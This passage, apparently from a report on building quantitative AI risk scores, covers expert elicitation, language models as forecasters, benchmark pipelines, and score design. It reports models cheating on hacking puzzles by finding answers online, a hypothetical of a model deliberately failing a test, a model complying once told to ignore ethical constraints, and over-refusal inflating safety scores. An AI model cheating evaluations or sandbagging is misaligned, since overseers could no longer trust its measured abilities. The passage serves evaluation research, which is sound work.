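Suppose an expert's best guess for a step is 30%, and the expert is 80% confident that the true value is between 15% and 50%. The computer searches for a beta distribution that peaks at 30% and has 80% of its area between those bounds. The distribution with parameters 4 and 8 peaks at 30% and has 82% of its area in that range, which is close. Its average is 33%, higher than the best guess because the range extends further above 30% than below it.

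If the expert gave the same best guess and bounds but were only 50% confident in the bounds, the fitted curve would be much flatter and its average would be about 41%. Expected harm would rise by almost a quarter. Experts probably don't expect their confidence figure to have this effect, so it makes sense to show them the fitted curve and ask whether it matches what they believe.

### The Cybench pilot

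In March 2025, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried the method on a single step of an attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In their scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company with targeted emails, then has to develop and deploy malware there. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at the malware step without AI. The team asked how that chance would change if the group had an AI system that could solve each of five Cybench puzzles.

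Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what it was asking. The workshop was online and lasted two hours, with 15 minutes per puzzle: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The experts worked in two groups, and the five who remained gave these final estimates on average:

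| Hardest puzzle solved | Fastest human team | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the three experts in Group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in Group B said 38%. The average of all five is 58%, which is not close to any expert's answer. If everything else in the scenario stayed the same, expected harm would be about 1.5 times the baseline using Group B's answer and 2.9 times using Group A's. The average hides this difference, so anyone using the curve should run the calculation separately for each group's view.

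The groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles are isolated challenges, while developing real malware involves many messy, connected problems. It also thought few criminals know how to use a language model well. More precise test results wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help either. They called for tests closer to real attacks, such as trials comparing people working with and without AI.

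The discussions may also have widened the split between the groups. One participant in Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. In Group A, one expert went from 40% to 55% on the fourth puzzle, closer to colleagues who were at 60%. With only two groups, it's impossible to tell whether the groups differed from the start or their members talked each other into a shared view.

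Some of the problems were simpler. Group A's average estimate dropped from the second puzzle to the third because experts thought that Unbreakable was tedious rather than difficult and that its long solving time was misleading. Participants saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, so some felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Participants also asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or consistently. A later rule requiring nine successes in ten attempts settles the last question.

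### Nine experts and fifty questions

The later study covered a whole scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving bounds, a confidence figure and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. The experts did this in their own time, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and then made all the estimates again.

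SaferAI estimates that this one scenario takes about $10,000 and eight weeks. Nine people each making 50 estimates twice produce 900 estimates at about $11 each, which is cheap for expert time. But doing this for all nine of SaferAI's scenarios would cost about $90,000, and changing the benchmark would require new curves.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable, while the spread for probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no ceiling. Even so, quantities deserve more of the experts' time than probabilities, because it's easier to overestimate the number of attackers by a factor of two than the chance of success, and either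 error doubles the expected harm.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts further from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should have if they knew how reliable they were. The correlation was 0.38 on average but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts' ranges were almost unrelated to their distance from the group's average. This isn't a test of accuracy, because that average could itself be wrong. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave identical answers for every level of capability on one factor. Both could be sincere opinions, but they look more like lapses of attention, which are understandable over 50 questions.

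### Language models as estimators

SaferAI simulated specialists by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five people with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so if its estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each half of the humans', its total is an eighth of theirs. This helps to explain why the two groups' estimates of total risk differed tenfold even though they agreed closely on the attack steps.

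The simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and they sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system. Predicting less harm is a logical error here, because the prompt specified that the more capable system could also do everything the weaker one could. The language model may instead have rated the supposedly harder task as easier.

Lorenz and Fritz reran both of SaferAI's studies with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, using panels of five simulated experts who revised their answers after reading a summary. In the pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points and were higher. In the ransomware scenario, both panels were again close to the humans on probabilities but not on quantities. This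 time, however, GPT-5.1's quantities were nearer to the human figures, and Opus 4.1's estimates of additional attackers and attempts were higher than the humans' at high levels of capability. Language models therefore don't all give low estimates for quantities, so no standard correction would work.

One of the gaps came from the wording of a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay lose $550,000. The question asked about the amount paid, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount when a victim pays, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of capability. Opus 4.1 started close to the median and rose to 1.7 times the median at the top level. Multiplying by the 30% too early makes the damage exactly 70% too low, the same as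 the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison. That may be a coincidence, but a similar misreading could account for some of the difference there too.

This mistake could be found because the language models had written out their reasoning, whereas a human expert who made the same mistake might leave only a number and a short note. It was also easy to fix, because nobody had to reconvene a panel.

Panels of simulated experts, however, give a poor idea of how uncertain an estimate is. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same language model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average before reading the summary and 0.5 points apart afterwards. Estimates from the same persona on two different language models were 4.8 points apart before and 4.4 points apart afterwards. Agreement among five personas on one language model therefore means very little. An analyst would learn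 more about the uncertainty by comparing the first answers of several language models.

Nobody can yet check these estimates against the real quantities. Lorenz and Fritz instead tested their panels on the known success rates of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks. When one result was hidden, the panels of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 predicted it with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for averaging the other systems' results. This shows that language models know a lot about how AI systems compare, but the test didn't cover predicting how many criminals will adopt one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that human experts disagree so much on these topics that even the figures used to judge the language models are uncertain. It recommends putting simulated experts through the same kind of structured process as people.

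### Asking about each step or about the total

All of these studies collect estimates about parts of an attack and use a computer to multiply them. In an online exchange with SaferAI, a critic questioned whether this works better than describing the AI system to experts and asking them how much damage it will do in a year. Experts who answer the direct question can use everything they know about the system, including much that two benchmarks don't capture. They can also allow for how people react. If an attack becomes very profitable, far more criminals will try it, and if companies start losing a lot of money, they will improve their defences.

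The critic also objected to the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they disagree about how the steps combine, which the modeller decided without asking them.

Suppose two experts both accept every number in the calculation for Model B, which gives $6 million a year, so a survey about the steps would show them in full agreement. They could still expect different totals. One thinks the profits would triple the number of attackers, so she expects $18 million. The other thinks firms would respond by halving the attackers' success rate, so he expects $3 million.

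SaferAI replied that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and cited older research in which breaking up a question improved people's estimates. Experts interpreted even narrow questions differently, so if they were asked about total harm, each might imagine a different scenario. An estimate of total harm also doesn't show which step or factor the risk comes from, which defenders need to know to decide what to protect. SaferAI conceded that it didn't know whether asking easier questions still improves the final estimate after the answers are multiplied together. Its models could include links such as the one between profit and the number of attackers, but someone would have to estimate the strength of each link, and a bad estimate might be worse than leaving the link out.

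Splitting a question can also create the confusion that SaferAI wants to avoid. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow parts of a step may each assume a different mechanism, so their combined figure may not correspond to any possible attack.

The critic seems right about the total and SaferAI about the explanation. Missing a threefold change in the number of attackers matters more than refining the chance of a single step when a regulator will compare the score with a limit. But a total is almost useless for deciding which defence to improve. Asking both kinds of question adds little work once the experts have been assembled, and a large gap between the answers would show that the model has left out something the experts think is important. SaferAI said it would like to ask both but hadn't had the time or money.

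### The survey on computer worms

GovAI did ask both kinds of question in its study of AI-enabled computer worms. It invited 33 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered in a second wave that winter. All of them read a 16-page briefing that left out GovAI's own estimates to avoid influencing theirs.

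The survey compared a baseline, in which AI stopped improving, with an imagined study finding that frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers develop "elite exploits" within three months of full-time work. Elite exploits are attack tools that spread without anyone clicking on anything and take control of widely used software. The survey asked respondents to assume, by default, that anyone could download the AI models and run them without safeguards. In effect, it measured only two points on the curve from capability to harm.

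GovAI's risk model is much simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from lone hackers to states, it multiplies the chance that the class is able to launch a damaging worm by the chance that someone in it is willing to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, then:

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

In an invented case with only two classes of attacker, states are 90% likely to be able to attack and 10% likely to be willing, so their chance of attacking in a year is 9%. Lone hackers are 5% likely to be able and 60% likely to be willing, so their chance is 3%. The chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − 0.91 × 0.97, or about 12%, and with $10 billion of damage per attack, the expected damage is $1.2 billion. If AI raises the hackers' chance of being able to 50%, their chance of attacking rises to 30% and the expected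 damage to $3.6 billion. AI adds the most risk in classes where many people are willing to attack but few are able to.

The model covers only the first major attack because that attack could lead to better defences or inspire imitators, and GovAI didn't try to predict which. Under the model, the imagined test result would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. The direct questions covered all worm attacks in 2026, and respondents' median answers put total expected damage in the tens of billions. The two results measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. They also aren't independent, because the same people supplied many of the inputs to both after reading the same briefing, though GovAI itself estimated the damage per attack for the risk model.

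GovAI, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave broadly similar estimates of the total risk. They disagreed strongly about its parts, especially how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. This points away from SaferAI's finding that people agree more easily on narrow questions, though the survey was small and similar medians can hide wide differences between individuals. GovAI also said that its breakdown of the risk might have been better with a separate term for the number of attackers in each class. Anyone who had answered only the narrow questions could not have corrected for that omission.

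An estimate of the risk if AI reaches a given capability stays useful even when progress is faster than expected. The median expert expected AI to achieve the imagined result in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. GovAI now considers both dates conservative because Claude Mythos, which Anthropic developed after most of the answers came in, was much better at writing exploits than earlier models.

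*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 working paper, put similar questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Developers can run such a test, so the survey links a measurable score to a fivefold rise in estimated risk.

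### Weekly forecasts by language models

Language models can also answer the direct question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public website where language models forecast catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of four forecasts.

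The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which announced the project in September, explains that the panel consists of the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. The first panel had two models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and two from Anthropic, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. They gave these chances of a catastrophe in which AI is the immediate cause and at least 10% of the world's people die:

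| Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% by Opus 5 to 7.5% by GPT-6 Astra. Human experts who answered a similar question in May and June 2026 gave 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100. The language models were mostly more pessimistic than the experts, the reverse of SaferAI's result for ransomware.

AIRO also links risk to measured capability. Each language model forecasts the highest score any AI system will have on the Epoch index in six months, then forecasts the risk again assuming faster or slower progress than that. In September, the median forecast for March 2027 was 176. When the language models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the forecast chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

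That factor includes more than the effect of releasing a more capable model. A high score in March would also be a sign that AI is progressing faster in general, with more investment and more capable systems to follow, and the forecasts reflect all of that. The index measures the best system in the world, so a developer can't use it to find out whether Model A or Model B is more dangerous.

One reason to trust the forecasts is that a language model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own forecasting test. But success on questions that can be scored within months is weaker evidence of accuracy about 2050, and weaker still about events that have never happened. The four forecasters also probably learned from much of the same writing about AI risk, so their agreement to within a few percentage points is less reassuring than agreement among four people who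 had studied the question separately.

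## Running the calculation automatically

A strictly automated risk score always gives the same score from the same inputs. People make and record every judgement before the capability measurements arrive, and the computer only applies those judgements. AIRO publishes new forecasts every week without a human forecaster, but it isn't automated in this sense because a language model makes a fresh judgement for each forecast.

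For Models A and B, people chose the three tests of network attack, the weight given to raising privileges, the curve that converts a test score into a chance of success, and the $5 million limit. A computer could repeat the calculation for a thousand models, but every score would still depend on those choices.

Automation also affects which tests people choose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten-government International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automated grading favours abilities that a machine can easily mark. Multiple-choice questions about viruses are much easier to automate than a laboratory trial with 153 people, though the trial gives better evidence of what novices can do. The guide recommends preregistration, which means approving the experiments and a draft of the report before testers start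 work on the model.

A model's answers vary between runs, even at the setting that should make them least random. If a language model marks the answers, its marks can vary too, so the pipeline has to save both the answers and the marks. Anyone who recalculates the score from the saved marks should get exactly the same result, but someone who reruns the tests should expect a slightly different one.

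### Running the tests

EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index of September 2026, the one with a capability slider, is a good example to follow from start to finish because its code and data are public. Emmerson and colleagues sorted its 19 benchmarks into four areas from the EU Code of Practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

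The pipeline first gives the model each item as published. This result doesn't count towards the score, because the model may have seen the item in training. The pipeline then makes four alterations. It rewords the item, switches it between formal and casual language, reframes it (for example as "How would one do this?"), and asks the model to reconsider its first answer. Finally, it places the request in a simulated deployment, with a job description for the AI system, invented documents and a conversation history. Another language model, Hermes 4 70B, writes the rewordings and the simulated deployments.

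In one published example, Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements, but complied when the request came from an invented political consultant. However, the job description in that scenario also included an instruction to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", even though Emmerson and colleagues had instructed Hermes to leave out rules about conduct. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the realistic setting or the instruction to ignore ethics changed the model's answer.

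A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm (Wilson interval 75% to 89%). The share was lowest for manipulation items, at 67%, and only half of the reworded ones passed. Hermes writes three versions of each item. If each version independently has a one-in-six chance of testing something else, about 42% of items have at least one version that does.

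Testers also need to record which version of the model they ran, which company hosted it, what settings they used and whether its safeguards were on. The International Network notes that the same model can perform worse on one host than on another, for instance because the host has compressed it to save memory. A risk score from a degraded copy would be too low. The guide suggests comparing a few early results with published scores before paying for the full run.

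### Grading the answers

The index uses fixed rules to mark multiple-choice questions and others with a reference answer. For the rest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each apply the benchmark's marking criteria separately. Emmerson and colleagues compared their marks with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

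κ measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Overall, κ with the human raters was 0.78 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.82 between the two human raters. The automated graders therefore agreed with the human raters about as well as the human raters agreed with each other. On manipulation, however, κ between GPT-5.6 Luna and the human raters was only 0.66.

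Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the 95 sampled answers. Ten of the 12 were among the 15 answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its perfect agreement with people in that area is based on only five answers. A grader probably refuses most often when an answer contains dangerous detail. Dropping those answers would make the tested model look safer, and relying on the other grader would leave them without a second score, where one is most useful. Both options are easy to automate, but the designer should choose one in advance and publish the number of refusals.

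The choice of grader can also change the results. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, a 2026 framework for checking whether models' answers follow from their reasoning, tried three language models as the grader and found the choice "consequential". It used one grader throughout to keep every measurement on the same scale. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, instead uses panels of three graders from different developers on its main test of office work, to reduce bias towards models from a grader's own family. It always gives each marking criterion to the same grader, which keeps the results comparable.

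The Systemic Risk Index uses two graders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those companies' models also have the best scores. The graders' agreement with human raters makes a large bias unlikely, but 95 answers across 18 models is only about five per model, too few to rule out a small one.

### Checking for failures

A model can get a correct answer by cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes solution contamination, where the model finds the solution somewhere, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic marking. On Cybench, the set of 40 hacking puzzles, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did.

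NIST's evaluators had too many transcripts to read by hand. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (NIST, 2025) describes how they gave each transcript to three language models, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. Each model rated its confidence that cheating had occurred from 1 to 10, and NIST reported cases where the average rating was at least 5. By this count, successful cheating occurred in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs and 0.1% of runs on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Rates this low hardly affect an average score, but they could matter more in SaferAI's calculation, which represents a system by the hardest puzzle it can solve.

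The reviewers make mistakes too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer needs the full instructions the model received, or it may mistake a permitted shortcut for cheating. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists basic questions that remain open, such as how much a reviewer's findings vary when it rereads the same transcripts. People should therefore check a random sample of transcripts, including some in which the reviewers found nothing.

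The calculation also needs a rule for technical faults. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, has a person review any question that still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent failures. But on its test of automating office software, a task that ends in an error scores zero. That penalty is reasonable on a capability leaderboard, but in a risk score it would make a model look safer whenever a fault such as a broken connection interrupted a task.

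### Scaling and combining the results

Some tests compare models head-to-head and give each an Elo rating, as used in chess. These ratings can shift when new models join. For its test of office work, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model enters the index, then converts it with (Elo − 500) / 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5.

The Systemic Risk Index already has its safety results on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer, and combines them in two ways. In the average, the simulated deployment counts for half and the four alterations share the other half. In the worst case, each item counts only at its lowest result across all five. Three of the 18 models show the difference:

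| | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest drop and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the largest. Llama and Gemma are almost tied on average but more than 14 points apart in the worst case. The worst case is usually more relevant to misuse, because an attacker who is refused can reword the request.

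Part of the fall in the worst-case score comes from the number of versions tested. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will be safe on all five versions of an item only 59% of the time. Adding a sixth version lowers this to 53%, though the model is no more dangerous. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only when every model is tested on the same number of versions.

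The overall safety score is the plain average of the four areas. Loss of control has only one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions about things like whether the model wants power or survival. That benchmark determines a quarter of the overall score, while each of the 11 manipulation results on the dashboard determines about 2%. A developer could raise the overall score a lot by training a model to give reassuring answers about itself.

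Emmerson and colleagues also left some tests out of the grade, including WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Anthropic's models score 85.7 for safety in the weapons area, and would score 59.8 if WMDP counted equally with the two graded tests. Leaving WMDP out makes sense if the safety score should reflect only behaviour, but the index then accounts for capability only through a measure of general ability.

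That measure is the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is the c in the slider formula, s^(1−w) × (100−c)^w. At w = 0.5, a model with s = 80 and c = 60 gets 56.6. If worst-case results lowered the safety score s from 80 to 60, the final score would fall by less than eight points, to 49.0. Moving the slider to give capability more weight also makes the score less sensitive to bad behaviour.

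The published table gives each safety score to two decimal places without error bars. A computer can add them by repeatedly drawing a new set of items at random from each benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculating the whole score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. All the versions of an item have to stay together in each draw, because they aren't independent evidence. NIST recommends a statistical model that treats both the questions and the answers as sources of variation. In its tests on 22 AI models, this kind of statistical model often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Neither approach corrects for a biased grader or an altered prompt that tests the wrong thing.

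### Versions, gaps and overrides

Every published score needs a version number so that people can trace it to the exact calculation. The International Network recommends a three-part number such as 1.0.0. The last part changes for a bug fix, the middle for an addition or adjustment, and the first for a significant redesign. For a risk score, the version should cover the graders, weights, curves and thresholds as well as the tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three older grading models with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated another test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. The company moved all its published scores to the new version.

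The version should also cover any outside index used in the calculation. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 59 at its highest reasoning setting. Version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' index, which the Systemic Risk Index uses, gives the same model 47 at the same setting, mainly because the tests are harder. The model's average safety score is 83.70. With w = 0.5, replacing 59 with 47 would raise its final score from 58.6 to 66.6, so the model would look eight points safer without having changed.

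The same thing can happen year after year, because Artificial Analysis makes its index harder as models improve. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out. Claude Opus 5 later reached 63, then dropped to 51 on version 4.3. Making the index harder helps separate the best current models, but 100 − c may hardly change while models become much more capable. To show a trend, a risk score needs a measure that stays comparable over time, such as Epoch AI's linked scale.

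The work needed to rescore old models depends on what changed. If only the formula changed, the scores can be recalculated from the saved marks. If the grader changed, the new one can mark the saved answers. New tests require running the old models again, which may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn them. Scoring the same models with both the old and new methods for a while would show how much of a jump, such as the one in Concordia AI's indices, comes from the change in method.

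A missing result should stay labeled as missing through to the final score. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a gallery of models that includes their Intelligence Index scores. When version 5.0 of the index came out, Raschka marked models without a new score as "N/A", even if they had a score on the previous version. The gallery does accept estimates from Artificial Analysis for models whose independent evaluation is pending. A risk score should show whether each input is measured, estimated or missing, since a release decision might depend on an estimate.

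People will sometimes have good reason to override the calculated score. If investigators found that Model A had deliberately failed the privilege-escalation test, a safety team would be right to reject its low score. The team should keep the original score on record next to the replacement, with the date, the reason, the evidence and the name of whoever approved the change. If overrides nearly always lower the score, outsiders can ask whether the formula is too cautious or the company is too eager to release. If the same override recurs, it should become a rule in the next version of the formula and apply to every model.

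### When developers aim at the score

A score that affects sales or release decisions gives developers a reason to improve the number without improving the model. Most of the evidence for this comes from capability leaderboards, where developers want high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking on which some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which on a standard Elo scale raises the chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 57%.

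Developers can also use different models for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" in this way. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.

It isn't clear how much this distorts scores overall. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported and ten that they hadn't. If developers were tuning to the reported benchmarks or choosing favourable ones, models should look better on those nine. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison could have missed a modest effect, and developers may also tune to tests they never report.

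A risk score gives developers an incentive to make their models look weak or well behaved. Suppose Model B's developer must add safeguards if the model scores at least 0.5 on all three network tests. With ten runs per test, this rule misses Model B 42% of the time. If the developer could repeat the whole evaluation three times and submit the most favourable result, it would have about an 80% chance of avoiding the safeguards. The rules should therefore require developers to register every evaluation before it starts and report all the results. Developers should also have to use the same version of the model in every test, so that they can't use a cautious version for the safety tests and a more capable one for everything else.

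The easiest way to raise a safety score may be to make the model refuse more. Emmerson and colleagues tested models on legitimate security questions, giving higher scores for fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's models scored 54.6 and Mistral's 98.8. The researchers left this test out of the grade because it doesn't measure danger, so a model that refused every security question would lose no points in the cyber area. By contrast, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

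Private tests make tuning harder. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight on tests with private questions or answers to 40% in September, then raised it to 45% in version 4.3. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders can't inspect private questions for mistakes or check whether they measure the right thing.

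The Systemic Risk Index relies on altered prompts instead and makes everything public. Together, the four alterations changed no model's safety score by more than 3.5 points, which suggests that models hadn't just memorised safe answers to the original wording. But a developer can download the pipeline, generate thousands of similar prompts and train a model on them without the alterations revealing it. A publisher could keep the code open, hold back a random fifth of the items, and compare each model's results on the public and private parts. A model that did much better on the public items would probably have been trained on them or on similar ones.

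## Explaining where a score comes from

An explanation of a risk score can cover how the calculation works, which inputs raised the result most, or why those inputs should lead to harm. Model A's expected harm of $4.57 million a year is 1,000 attempts multiplied by the chance of completing all three steps and by $50,000 of damage. The model's skill at gaining access to networks raised the result most. Explaining why that skill should lead to more crime requires a further claim about the world, for instance that many criminals can't get into networks on their own and would use an AI system to do it.

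Publishers often leave out this last kind of explanation. GovAI found few published risk models that explain how AI's hacking abilities would cause harm. In its own model of computer worms, GovAI explains this by identifying the main bottleneck as developing elite exploits, a claim critics can dispute directly.

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, listed five properties that any risk metric should have, and three more for a metric that summarises others:

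| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reliable | The value stays the same if the system hasn't changed, whoever measures it |
| Valid | The metric measures what it is supposed to measure |
| Significant | A difference between two values reflects a meaningful difference in risk |
| Applicable | The metric works for different types of model |
| Monotonic | Improving the model in the relevant respect improves the metric |
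| Understandable (summary) | The intended reader can interpret it, if necessary with examples of good and bad values |
| Explainable (summary) | The publisher can show how the calculation works and what each input contributed |
| Context-aware (summary) | An input counts for more where the use makes it more important |

A score can be explainable without being significant or valid. The arithmetic means of 0.633 for Model A and 0.600 for Model B are easy to explain, but a small change in the weights reverses their order, so the gap isn't significant in this sense. Explaining the arithmetic also can't establish validity, which depends on whether the inputs should be expected to lead to harm.

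### Scores that people can add up

A weighted sum can be explained by listing its terms. Model A's 0.633 consists of 0.300 for gaining access, 0.300 for moving through the network and 0.033 for raising privileges. Model B gets 0.200 for each. Model A is 0.1 higher on access, 0.1 higher on movement and 0.167 lower on privileges, so its total is 0.033 higher.

Point-based scoring systems use weights simple enough to add up in your head. For example, doctors use CHADS₂ to estimate stroke risk. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. An 80-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has four points, which a table converts to a risk of 8.5%, compared with 1.9% at zero points and 18.2% at six. Ustun and Rudin explain in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016)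 that users can see how changing an input would change the result, and can override the result for a good reason.

A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Ustun and Rudin instead have a computer search for the small whole numbers that best fit recorded outcomes. They used this method with Massachusetts General Hospital to build 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in intensive-care patients from six items, such as earlier seizures and certain patterns of brain activity. The data came from 5,427 brain recordings. Up to rounding, a score of s points corresponds to this probability of a seizure in the next 24 hours:

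probability = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − s))

This gives a risk of 12% for a score of one, 50% for three and 88% for five. The method can also exclude scoring systems that contradict medical knowledge, such as one in which earlier seizures lower the risk. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a better result on a hacking test never lowers the risk score.

Simple scores can be accurate. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) compared methods on a set of credit data. A point score with four inputs ranked borrowers almost as well as a standard statistical model with eight. With either, a borrower who got into trouble had about an 84% chance of a higher risk score than one who didn't. An older point-scoring method with three inputs had arithmetic that was just as easy to follow, but its figure was 51%, barely better than chance.

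Simplifying a score can also introduce errors that readers won't notice. A common shortcut is to fit a statistical model, scale its weights so that the largest is 5, and round them. Ustun and Rudin tried this on records of 22,530 released prisoners. The rounded score ranked prisoners by risk of rearrest almost as well as their own method's score, but its stated probabilities differed from the observed rates by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 points for their method.

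Capability measurements are continuous, so a point score for AI would need cut-offs. For example, a model might get two points if it measures at least 0.5 on raising privileges. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes newer methods that choose the cut-offs and the points together. All of these methods learn from hundreds or thousands of cases with known outcomes, and no such data exists for harm from AI. For now, experts would have to choose the points, as they did for CHADS₂.

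### Dividing up a product

Expected harm in the invented attack is a product, so the effect of one test's result depends on the results of the others. Without AI, expected harm is $1.00 million. If only the chance of gaining access rises to Model A's level, expected harm increases by $1.80 million. If the other two chances are already at Model A's level, the same change adds $2.94 million, because more of the attackers who get in finish the attack.

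Shapley values deal with this by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. For input i out of n inputs:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum covers all n! orders. P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v(P) is the expected harm when the inputs in P are at Model A's level and the rest are at their level without AI. With three inputs there are six orders, which give these contributions in millions of dollars:

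| Order of change | Access | Movement | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access, movement, privileges | 1.80 | 1.01 | 0.76 |
| Access, privileges, movement | 1.80 | 1.21 | 0.56 |
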